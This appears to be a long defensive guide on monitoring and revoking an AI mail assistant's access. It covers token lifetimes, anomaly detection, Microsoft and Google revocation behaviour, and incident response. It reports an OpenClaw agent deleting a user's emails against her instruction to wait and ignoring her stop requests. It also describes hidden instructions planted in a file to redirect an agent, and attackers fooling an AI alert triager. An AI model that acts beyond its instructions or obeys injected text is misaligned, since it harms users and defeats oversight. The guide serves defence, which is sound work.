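*N* = *r* × (*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>revoke</sub>)

Here *r* is the rate of actions. The three times are how long someone takes to notice the problem, how long they take to decide what to do, and how long revocation needs to take effect.

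Suppose a thief with the assistant's token reads 10 messages a second. An alert appears after 20 minutes, the administrator takes 10 minutes to decide, and revocation takes another 60 minutes to take effect. In those 90 minutes, the thief could read 54,000 messages. Maria has only 40,000, so the thief would finish after about 67 minutes. At one message every 30 seconds, roughly the pace of a person reading quickly, the thief would read only 180 messages in the full 90 minutes.

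| Situation | Messages exposed |
|---|---|
| 10 a second, 90-minute response | 54,000, more than the whole mailbox |
| 10 a second, immediate detection and decision, 60 minutes for revocation | 36,000 |
| 10 a second, 90-minute response, limit of 5,000 requests a day | 5,000 |
| One every 30 seconds, 90-minute response | 180 |

In this example, a better detector would help little. Even if the administrator noticed the theft at once and needed no time to decide, the thief would still read 36,000 messages before the revocation took effect. To keep half the mailbox unread, the firm would have to notice the theft, decide what to do and revoke access within 33 minutes. The 60-minute revocation delay is an assumption, and actual delays vary with the provider and the type of token.

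A limit of 5,000 requests a day would stop the thief after 8 minutes and 20 seconds, until the daily reset. A response that takes several hours may therefore expose no more messages than one that takes 90 minutes, but if the theft runs past the reset, the thief gets another 5,000 requests. The cap that Gerke reports applies to requests, not messages, and all of the vendor's customers share it, so the real number of exposed messages could be higher or lower.

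The formula counts actions and ignores how harmful each one is. One message with false bank details can cost more than 10,000 stolen newsletters.

Attackers can work quickly without AI agents. The thief who exported Cloudflare's support cases took under four minutes, with no reported use of an agent. With agents, legitimate software may work at that pace more often, which would make a fast thief harder to distinguish from normal activity. In some cases, a long delay before anyone notices matters more than the attacker's speed. Biometric Update describes an attacker who persuaded an exposed agent at METR, an AI research organisation, to reveal a key for a paid model. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, and METR estimated that the credits used were worth about $600,000.

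### Rare misuse and false alarms

Automatic detection should shorten the response, but it runs into a problem of numbers. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one of them is misused. The detector catches 99 per cent of misused sessions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal ones. On an average day it produces 0.99 true alerts and 0.01 × 9,999, or about 100, false ones. The chance that any given alert is real is

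0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098

or slightly under 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem: when the thing sought is rare, even a small error rate on everything else swamps it. Reducing false alarms to one for each true alert would require an error rate of 0.01 per cent, a hundred times lower.

At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about eight and a half hours a day. A firm with 200 sessions a day and the same rate of misuse would see only two false alarms a day, which an administrator could check in ten minutes. But real misuse would occur once every 50 days, after about 100 false alarms, and the administrator could develop the same fatigue as a user who confirms every message.

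Revoking access automatically as soon as an alert appears would limit the damage an agent can do at 10 messages a second. But attacks are rare, and with 10,000 sessions, automatic revocation would also cut off about 100 legitimate ones a day. Employees would soon ask the administrator to turn it off.

A temporary slowdown would be less disruptive, because a legitimate task would continue slowly without losing its connection. The mail provider would have to enforce the limit. In the earlier example, the thief reads 12,000 messages in the 20 minutes before the alert. If the provider then limited the assistant to one message every 30 seconds, the thief would read only 140 more in the remaining 70 minutes, for a total of 12,140 instead of the whole mailbox.

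Combining weak signals can also reduce false alarms. An unusual volume of reading is more suspicious if the assistant is also calling from a new network and Maria has just signed in from an unfamiliar computer. In Canale's simulation, a system that combined signals about connected people, devices and services found 71 per cent of attacks with at most ten false alarms a day, compared with 7 per cent for the baselines alone. Canale treats this as a best case because the simulated company recorded everything and could link every account to its devices. On real login records from the Los Alamos laboratory, which lacked those links, his systems found the planted attacks within the same limit only once.

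A language model can also read the alerts first. Canale's models dismissed 90 per cent of the false alarms they read, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks. Attackers could make this worse by writing innocent explanations into fields they controlled. When fixed rules determined which alerts the model could close, a complete system using Gemini 4 found 61 per cent of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. It found only 17 per cent of attacks of the types Canale had left out when tuning it. An attack on a new kind of mail assistant might well be of an unfamiliar type.

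### What an agent's tool calls reveal

Hours and places are poor signals for an agent, but the order and purpose of its actions may be better ones. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector that learns from the sequence of tools an agent calls. Their main example is an agent that asks patients about symptoms and suggests a hospital department. The detector works in four steps:

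1. It collects tool calls from normal tasks at a gateway, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, and works out which calls normally lead to which.
2. It splits long sequences into short units. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may see orthopaedics or psychiatry first, so each referral becomes a separate unit and their order does not matter.
3. A language model turns similar units into rules. For example, knee pain or arm pain may lead to orthopaedics.
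4. The detector checks the order of the calls in each new task, then whether they make sense together.

The order check would catch an agent that recommends a department before asking about symptoms. The second check would catch one that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even though the calls are in the usual order. For Maria's assistant, the second check might catch an invoice sent to someone other than the accountant.

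Liu and colleagues tested the hospital agent and a purchasing agent, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sequences. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, their detector caught 96.3 per cent of the abnormal hospital sequences, and 96.7 per cent of its alerts were correct. The model on its own caught 77.7 per cent. When the sequences were not split, the share of correct alerts fell to 65 per cent.

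The detector would be much less useful at a realistic rate of misuse. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test that had about as many normal sequences as abnormal ones. They imply false alarms on about 3.3 per cent of normal hospital sequences and 7 per cent of normal purchasing sequences. If those rates held and one in 10,000 daily sessions were misused, the detector would raise between 330 and 700 false alarms a day and, on most days, one true alert.

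The researchers also tried the detector on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The agent works in five stages, from collecting information to writing a report. The company's own testers hid instructions in a file to change the order of these stages, for example by making the agent write its report before checking its findings. The detector caught 132 of 140 such changes. This is good evidence that a narrow agent can have a useful baseline, but the test did not measure how often the detector would have interrupted normal work.

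A general mail assistant would be harder for the detector because a legitimate task may produce a sequence it has never seen, such as when Maria first asks the assistant to compare two contracts. The detector also never discards a relationship it has learned between tools. That keeps the baseline stable, but if someone misused the agent during the learning period, the detector would treat that misuse as normal.

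The records may also lack the information an investigator needs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Its criteria for a logging system include recording the inputs and results of each action, any plan or reasons the agent gives, and the permissions that applied. Google's log of API calls can show that the assistant opened 300 messages. To judge whether it should have, an investigator also needs Maria's request, and the vendor may have the only record of it.

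### Microsoft's risk detections for agents

Microsoft has a commercial version of agent baselines in Entra ID Protection, its service for spotting risky accounts. The service learns each agent's normal activity and can flag the agent for six reasons:

- It tries to reach a resource it does not usually use.
- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach a resource it has no permission for.
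- It signs in on behalf of a user whose own account looks risky.
- Its activity matches an attack pattern that Microsoft knows.
- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised it.

Only the first two checks compare the agent with its own history, and none depends on unusual hours or places. Microsoft seems to view those signals the same way. The check for failed attempts is especially useful when the agent's permissions are narrow. An agent that can open everything is never denied access, so a thief or a hidden instruction can send it anywhere without triggering that check.

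Machine speed makes the number of sign-ins a weaker measure of mail theft. With a one-hour access token and no quota, a thief reading 10 messages a second could read 36,000 without signing in again. A firm would also need to count the messages read.

Speed is a larger weakness. Microsoft classes all six detections as "offline", meaning it assesses the activity afterwards instead of during the sign-in. An administrator can set a policy that blocks an agent once its risk level is high. This removes most of the time needed to decide whether to block it, but the delay before detection remains. The service also covers only agents built on Entra Agent ID and requires a P2 licence. If the vendor of Maria's assistant had used an ordinary app registration on Microsoft 365, these detections would not apply.

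### An agent that would not stop

An accident in February 2026 shows both problems. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in another inbox and told it not to act until she said so. According to her posts, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it began deleting messages anyway. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini to shut down the software. According to the agent's later reply, it had moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive.

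Yue said the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, so a baseline from those weeks would have shown careful behavior. Her real inbox was much larger. She believes its contents filled the model's working memory, and that the software lost her instruction to wait when it compressed the earlier conversation to make room (a step called compaction). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find and might have missed something. Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on her account and the agent's reply, and a language model's description of its own past actions is weak evidence.

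Yue noticed the problem quickly and decided almost immediately what to do. Most of the harm she might have prevented happened while she was trying to stop the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she told the agent to stop twice, in different words, and that commenters later pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command. A panicking user cannot be expected to remember the exact word. For Maria, a control outside the conversation would be safer, such as a scope that does not allow deletion or a confirmation that the mail provider requires.

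In response, the agent added a permanent rule to its memory file, which survives compaction. That may make the same mistake less likely, but the rule is still text, and it works only if the language model follows it.

### How each control holds up

The judgements below apply to a general assistant like Maria's, running on a vendor's servers. Anomaly detection would work better for an agent with one narrow job.

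| Control | Against machine speed | Against missing baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Holds. Maria or her administrator decides before the first request, though a broad approval exposes more per minute | Holds. The decision depends on the permissions and the vendor, with no need for past behaviour |
| Scopes | Hold for forbidden actions, which fail at any speed. They do not slow permitted ones | Hold. Refused requests also give the firm a signal that needs no baseline |
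| Quotas | Strong against bulk reading: 5,000 messages instead of 40,000 in the example. Useless against one harmful message | Hold. The limit is the same for a new agent and an old one |
| Confirmation | Holds if the provider makes the action wait. Fails if the rule exists only in the agent's conversation | Holds if Maria can judge the particular action. Many requests make her less careful |
| Logs | Weakened. They help an investigation, but someone may read them only after the theft | Partly weakened. A separate client ID identifies the agent, but not what Maria asked it to do |
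| Anomaly detection | Weakened. At 10 messages a second, a 20-minute delay exposes 12,000 messages | Badly weakened. Hours and devices mean little, and legitimate tasks vary widely |
| Revocation | Weakened. Each minute of delay exposes another 600 messages at 10 a second | Works without a baseline, but only after someone has noticed the misuse |

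## Revoking access and containing the damage

Suppose an alert shows Maria's assistant calling Gmail from a network that the vendor doesn't recognise, and her administrator decides to cut off the assistant's access. "Revoking access" can mean at least five different actions, and each leaves some access working.

| Action | What it stops | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's process | The copy of the software that was running | Its tokens, a thief's copies of them, and jobs already passed to other services |
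| Revoke the tokens | Renewal, and at Google current requests too | At Microsoft, an access token already issued. The grant may also remain, ready for the next sign-in |
| Delete the grant | The assistant's access to Maria's account | Colleagues' grants. Maria may also be able to approve the assistant again |
| Block the client for the whole firm | New tokens for every employee who uses the assistant | Microsoft access tokens already issued, and anyone signed in as Maria |
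| Disable the user | Maria's sign-ins, and new tokens for apps acting as her | Colleagues' grants, apps with application permissions, and sessions on other websites |

Stopping the process worked for Summer Yue because OpenClaw ran on her own computer. Maria's assistant runs on the vendor's servers, so she would have to ask the vendor to stop it. Even that would not stop a thief with a copied token.

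Disabling Maria's account makes sense if someone has her password or is signed in as her. If only the vendor's tokens have leaked, disabling her account stops her from working and doesn't protect her colleagues. It is also slow to reverse. Microsoft warns that SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise a re-enabled account, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

Blocking the client is usually the better choice. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* compares several ways to do it. "Disable sign-in" applies in one organisation, so Maria's administrator can use it on an outside vendor's app. "Deactivate" applies in every organisation that uses the app, and only the organisation that registered it can use this option. The vendor should first remove the app's other owners, since an owner can reactivate it. Both actions preserve the app's settings for investigators, but existing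 access tokens remain valid until they expire. If the app is missing from the firm's list, the administrator can create an entry from its client ID and disable that entry.

### How long tokens last

Google's access tokens usually last an hour. Its refresh tokens normally have no fixed end date, but they stop working after six months of inactivity, a Google rule restated in Unified.to's developer guide *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026). Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default, or 24 hours for apps that run entirely inside a web page, and Microsoft issues a new one with each use.

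Neither limit is likely to cut off an assistant that renews its access every hour, even if Maria has forgotten about it. Microsoft also leaves the old refresh token valid when an app exchanges it for a new one. A thief who copied both the token and the client secret could therefore keep renewing access without interrupting the vendor's connection.

The table applies to an assistant that reads mail and runs on a vendor's server. CAE (continuous access evaluation) is a Microsoft mechanism for ending access tokens early.

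| Event | Google access token | Google refresh token | Microsoft access token | Microsoft refresh token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Usually 1 hour | Six months without use | Usually 60 to 90 minutes, up to 28 hours with CAE | 90 days, with a new token at each use |
| User changes password | Ends | Ends | Ends within minutes with CAE, otherwise at expiry | Survives |
| Administrator resets password | Ends | Ends | Ends within minutes with CAE, otherwise at expiry | Ends, unless the reset was in the Azure portal |
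| User revokes access | Ends | Ends | Probably runs to expiry | Ends |
| Administrator revokes access | Ends | Ends | Ends within minutes with CAE if the administrator revokes all the user's sessions, otherwise at expiry | Ends |
| Account suspended or disabled | Google's password rules don't cover this | Google's password rules don't cover this | Ends within minutes with CAE, otherwise at expiry | Cannot obtain new access tokens |

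Suspending a Google account should lock the assistant out too, but the administrator should revoke the app separately instead of relying on it.

### Whether a grant survives a password change

Security advice often warns that an app keeps its access after the user changes the password. The FBI gives this warning about consent phishing, and Huntress gives it about the tokens stolen by EvilTokens. Google and Microsoft treat app access after a password change differently.

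At Google, the warning is wrong for most mail apps. Chun and Winser (2016), in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, announced that from 5 October 2016 a password change would revoke the tokens of apps with Gmail scopes in business accounts. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* confirms that this now covers both access and refresh tokens, but has some exceptions:

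- Automations built in Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, keep their access even if they read mail.
- App passwords, separate passwords that some older mail programs use, keep working.
- A mail program connected through IMAP, an older mail protocol, can continue until its access token expires.
- An Android phone keeps its own account connection if the user changes the password on that phone.

The rule also applies only to tokens with mail scopes, so if the vendor held a separate token for Maria's cloud storage alone, that token might still work. A password change doesn't block the app either. Google issues a new token once the user signs in again, so a malicious app could prompt Maria to reconnect and regain access if she does.

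On Microsoft's services, the warning is correct for an assistant like Maria's. Microsoft's table of revocation events separates confidential clients, which keep a secret on a server, from public clients such as phone apps. A confidential client's refresh token stays valid if Maria changes her own password or resets it through the self-service page. It also stays valid if an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal, but a reset by an administrator in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre revokes it.

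Refresh tokens for public clients, by contrast, stop working when the user changes their password, if the user originally signed in with one. Huntress's warning therefore doesn't apply to some EvilTokens victims, though it is safer to assume it does. An administrator can revoke all of the user's refresh tokens, whatever their type, without working out which rule applies.

### Why a revoked access token can keep working

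Microsoft's access tokens are self-contained, signed statements from Entra of whom the token represents, what it permits and when it expires. Exchange checks the signature and reads the contents without contacting Entra to see whether anything has changed since the token was issued. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the security company ERNW, gives the example of an administrator who disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens during an attack. The attacker's existing access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

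The main alternative is an opaque token, which the mail service can't validate without checking with the authorization server. A revocation then takes effect at the next check. Microsoft considers a check on every request too resource-intensive. It also tried shortening token lifetimes, but says this made apps less reliable without eliminating the risk. Others proposed a revocation list that services could download, but the draft standard expired without being adopted.

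Continuous access evaluation has Entra notify the services instead of waiting for them to ask. If Maria's firm used Microsoft 365 and the vendor had built in support, it would work like this:

1. The assistant requests an access token and declares that it supports CAE.
2. The administrator revokes all of Maria's refresh tokens, and Entra notifies Exchange.
3. The assistant presents its access token. Exchange refuses it, although it has not expired.
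4. The assistant returns to Entra for a new token, and Entra asks Maria to sign in again.

Microsoft lists five events that trigger such a notice: someone disables or deletes the account, the password changes, an administrator turns on multi-factor authentication for the user, an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens, or Microsoft detects a high risk. The list does not include deleting one app's grant or blocking one app. Maria's administrator should therefore both block the assistant and revoke all her sessions, although she will have to sign in again everywhere.

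*Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens (CM0077)* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked. This is wrong for tokens with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), which became generally available in January 2022, but it is a good working assumption for other tokens.

Microsoft allows up to 15 minutes for a notice to take effect. ERNW measured the delay by revoking access and repeating a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW took only three measurements of each combination and treats them as rough indications. In the earlier example of a thief reading 10 messages a second, five minutes would expose 3,000 messages,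 compared with 36,000 in an hour.

ERNW also requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and found that 33 of the 740 it could check supported CAE. That low share matters less for a mail assistant, because Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Graph are among the 33. A more serious gap is that the client decides at each request whether to ask for a CAE token, so a thief who can use the vendor's refresh token could request an ordinary access token and keep using it until it expires. ERNW found that even Microsoft's own apps regularly request ordinary tokens. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) argues that, more than four years after CAE launched, these apps should use it whenever possible.

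Continuous access evaluation (CAE) can also lengthen exposure. Microsoft lets access tokens issued under CAE last up to 28 hours because it expects certain events to end them sooner. Deleting the assistant's grant isn't one of those events, so if the administrator does nothing else, a token could work until the next day. In ERNW's sample, 7 of the 33 services issued tokens with the longer lifetime. A firm can restore a lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting any "sign-in frequency" in its access policy. CAE doesn't cover guest accounts.

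CAE builds on the Shared Signals Framework, a set of open standards for sending security events between organisations. Microsoft cannot directly end a session that another application has issued, so disabling Maria's work account may leave her, or a thief, signed in on the assistant vendor's website. The vendor could end that session if it received a security event through the same standards. According to ERNW, however, Microsoft has no public interface that lets outside services join CAE.

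### Testing Google's claim of immediate revocation

According to Help Net Security, Google says that revoking an OAuth grant or a cloud agent's identity immediately ends the associated access. This is plausible for new requests to Gmail, because Google's rule for password changes shows that the company can cancel an access token before it expires. Nango, a company that builds software integrations, also says that removing an app from a Google account takes effect immediately.

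But the IMAP exception shows that Google doesn't end every session at once after a password change, and Help Net Security reports no measurements supporting the claim. How quickly access ends may also depend on how the administrator cuts it off. Google says that pausing data access stops its own Workspace agents' tasks immediately, while changes to the default access setting can take up to 24 hours. An outside assistant may not stop on the same schedule, so the administrator should revoke Maria's grant directly as well as change the firm's settings.

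The administrator can check the claim by connecting the assistant to a test mailbox, revoking the grant and repeating a harmless request every ten seconds, as ERNW did. Even if Google refuses the next request, revoking the grant doesn't delete mail that the vendor has already copied, recall a message that Gmail has accepted for sending, or end a thief's session in Maria's browser.

### The response, in order

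Microsoft's emergency instructions cover disabling the user, revoking sessions and disabling devices, but a misused mail grant requires further steps. The times below are reasonable targets, counted from the decision to act, for a 200-person firm whose administrator has prepared.

1. **0 to 5 minutes: preserve the logs.** Save the assistant's entry in the app list, including its client ID, scopes and users. Start exporting the logs, but don't wait for the export to finish.
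2. **5 to 10 minutes: block the client.** In Google's console, block the app under "API controls". In Microsoft's, disable sign-in for it.
3. **10 to 15 minutes: revoke.** Remove Maria's grant and end her sessions. Then watch the logs for further calls, for at least 90 minutes at Microsoft.
4. **15 to 45 minutes: check forwarding rules and sent mail.** Look for new filters and forwarding addresses. Search the sent and trash folders back to the first suspicious activity.
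5. **Within 4 hours: replace the most dangerous secrets in the mailbox.** Start with passwords and keys for payment systems and administrator accounts.
6. **The same day: find other users with the same grant.** Repeat the checks for each of them.
7. **The same day: ask the supplier about copied data.** Put the questions in writing and ask for a named contact.
8. **Within 24 hours: make a first decision on notification.** Review it as new facts arrive.

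The administrator saves the app's entry first because it may change or disappear after revocation. They then block the app before revoking its access so that the assistant can't ask Maria to reconnect in the meantime. Blocking and revoking are both easy to reverse if the alert is false, so the administrator doesn't need proof of theft before doing either.

Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026) shows that in June Microsoft added instructions for revoking a single user's sessions with a button in the admin centre. The earlier instructions relied on typed commands. If a thief may have signed in as Maria, the administrator should also disable her account and any device the thief has registered. EvilTokens attackers sometimes registered devices.

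If the search turns up a payment request that Maria didn't write, someone should phone the recipient at once, before continuing the search, because a bank may still be able to stop a transfer.

Replacing secrets takes the longest. Cloudflare had to replace 104 tokens, and a mailbox of 40,000 messages may contain dozens of passwords and keys. If Maria's contained 60 and each took ten minutes to replace, the work would take ten hours. The administrator should also look for password reset messages that arrived after the suspicious activity began, because the thief may have used them to take over other accounts.

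The block protects Maria's colleagues from further use of the assistant's tokens, but a thief may already have read their mail. If 30 colleagues had connected the same assistant, a break-in at the vendor could have exposed all 31 mailboxes, including Maria's. The administrator can start by checking the mailboxes of people in finance and those with the most unusual activity.

The supplier can answer questions that the firm's logs cannot:

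- Did the thief obtain refresh tokens, the client secret, or both?
- Which messages and attachments did the assistant or the thief fetch?
- Which subcontractors hold copies, including the company that runs the language model?
- Has the vendor replaced the client secret and stopped any scheduled work?

Google's terms require the vendor to delete Maria's data once she disconnects, so the firm should immediately ask the vendor to keep its access logs, which may be the only record of what the thief read.

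Whom the firm must notify depends on the data and the law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Customers' contracts may set shorter deadlines. If neither the firm nor the vendor can establish which messages the thief read, the firm may have to assume the thief read them all.

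### When the agent has passed work to others

Suppose Maria's assistant uses an invoice-reading agent, which uses a translation agent. The firm's accounts assistant also uses the invoice reader. If the administrator withdraws only the permission that Maria's assistant gave the invoice reader, the invoice reader and translation agent should still be able to work for the accounts team.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent such arrangements as a delegation graph. Each agent is a node, and each permission that one agent gives another is an edge with a direction. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. Let *G* be the whole graph, *e* the withdrawn edge, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that such a path reaches. The agents that should lose authority are

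*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*})

An agent loses access if it had a path before the withdrawal and has none after it. In the example, no agent loses access, because the invoice reader and the translator both still have a path through the accounts assistant.

Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. Revoking the agent at the end of the withdrawn edge and everything below it would stop both the invoice reader and the translator, which would interrupt the accounts team. Revoking only the agents that the firm itself runs would leave some agents with authority they should have lost. For example, if the accounts assistant had never been involved and an outside company ran the translator, this method would stop the invoice reader but not the translator.

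Revocation software can also make a mistake when the administrator withdraws two permissions together. Each withdrawal alone leaves the invoice reader connected by the other path, so software that calculated the two effects separately and combined the results would revoke nothing, even though both paths were gone. In tests on 39,991 sets of withdrawn edges in random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one disconnected agent in about 21 per cent of cases.

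Liu, Yu and Jiang also replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a common agent framework. VERA preserved the agent in all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, while revoking everything below the edge stopped it each time. A method limited to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where authority crossed into another organisation. The workflows were controlled examples, so the results show that the methods differ but not how often firms will run into the problem.

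VERA determines which agents should lose authority but doesn't notify them, so an agent can keep acting until the revocation reaches it. VERA also assumes that one valid path is enough for an agent to keep its authority. If the firm's policy required both Maria and her manager to approve a payment agent, losing either approval should stop the agent, but the formula would wrongly let it continue.

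The invoice reader still has authority from the accounts team, so it should finish that team's invoices but stop working on Maria's, even though both jobs are of the same kind. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires each piece of work to record whose authority supports it. After revocation, an agent may continue a job only by explicitly switching it to another valid source of authority, so the invoice reader cannot automatically use the accounts team's permission to continue work that Maria's assistant started.

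### Queued actions, sent mail and copied data

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which every usual sign suggests that an agent has stopped. The controller has received confirmation of cancellation, revoked the token and seen the process exit. But the agent had already placed a job in another service's queue, where a worker can still carry it out. For Maria, the job might be an invoice that an outside mailing service will send on Monday. Cancelling a task through MCP asks a service to stop, but doesn't prove that all the underlying work has stopped either.

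The proposed remedy first prevents the agent from creating or passing on any more work under the old permission. Each service that could carry out an action then installs a "fence", which checks each action as it is about to run and refuses any that relies on that permission. The system reports that the agent's authority has ended only after every service has accounted for its queue. If any service cannot do this, the system reports "indeterminate", however long the administrator waits.

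In Zhu and Wang's simulated tests, which used no real mail provider, scheduled actions still went ahead in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the permission. In runs with the fence, it blocked those actions, even after a restart. For now, Maria's administrator has to ask the vendor for a list of scheduled work and cancel each item with the service that holds it.

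The outcome of an action may also be unknown. Suppose the assistant asked Gmail to send a message and the connection failed before Gmail replied. Revoking the grant prevents a second attempt, but as Zhou and Zhang point out, it doesn't show whether the first succeeded. The administrator should check the sent folder before telling anyone the message never went out.

Once a message has arrived or a thief has copied the mailbox, the firm can only limit the damage, by correcting a false invoice, replacing a leaked password or asking someone who received a contract by mistake to delete it. Although a vendor may honour its duty to delete Maria's mail, a thief will keep the copy, so the firm needs to replace any exposed secrets even after every token has stopped working.

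### Expiring grants

An expiring grant ends on a set date unless someone renews it, whereas the assistant can replace an expiring token without asking anyone. Google has announced time-limited approvals for agents and already has something similar for Google Cloud. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that an administrator's session limit also restricts refresh tokens for Cloud scopes. That limit doesn't apply to ordinary mail grants.

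Expiry is most useful for forgotten access. An employee who tries an assistant for a week and never disconnects it may leave a working token on the vendor's servers for years. With a 90-day limit, a later break-in at the vendor might expose only the people still using the product. The limit would do little against a thief who can copy a mailbox in an hour.

Short limits also take up employees' time. If each of the firm's 200 employees had two connected apps, a 90-day limit would mean about 1,600 renewals a year, or 31 a week, and many people would approve them without thinking. The firm could apply the 90-day limit only to apps that read or send mail and review the others once a year. Until Google supplies expiry dates, the administrator can track each mail app's expiry date in a calendar and remove the apps whose users don't ask to keep them.

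### When an employee leaves

If Maria leaves, the firm should end her assistant's access on the same day as her own. Software can start this automatically. Google supports SCIM, a standard that lets a firm's identity system deactivate a Workspace account in real time. Microsoft's provisioning service passes such changes to other applications, typically every 20 to 40 minutes.

Besides disabling Maria's account, the administrator should delete her grants before giving a successor access to her mailbox, close her account with the assistant's vendor, and ask the vendor to delete its copies of her data. Any automation she built under a separate identity needs a new owner or an end date. For applications that don't support automatic removal, Microsoft recommends a process such as a ticket that opens when an employee loses access. An offline laptop keeps its stored mail until it reconnects and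 the firm can erase it.

### Rehearsing revocation

A rehearsal can use a test mailbox with a few harmless messages and a fake password. The administrator connects the assistant, asks it to schedule a message for an hour later, and then carries out the response while timing it. The most important results are how long the assistant can still read mail after revocation, whether the scheduled message goes out, and whether the logs show which messages the assistant opened.

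The firm should give a second person the role needed to revoke access, because the alert may come while the administrator is on holiday. In Microsoft 365, a User Administrator can disable an ordinary employee's account, but disabling an administrator's account requires a more senior role. The second person also needs the vendor's security contact, the bank's fraud number and a way to reach colleagues without email, all stored outside the mailbox.

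A firm of this size probably needs to test only twice a year, and again whenever the vendor changes how the assistant connects. For example, if the assistant moves to Google's MCP servers in February, the firm should retest because measurements taken on the old connection may no longer apply.
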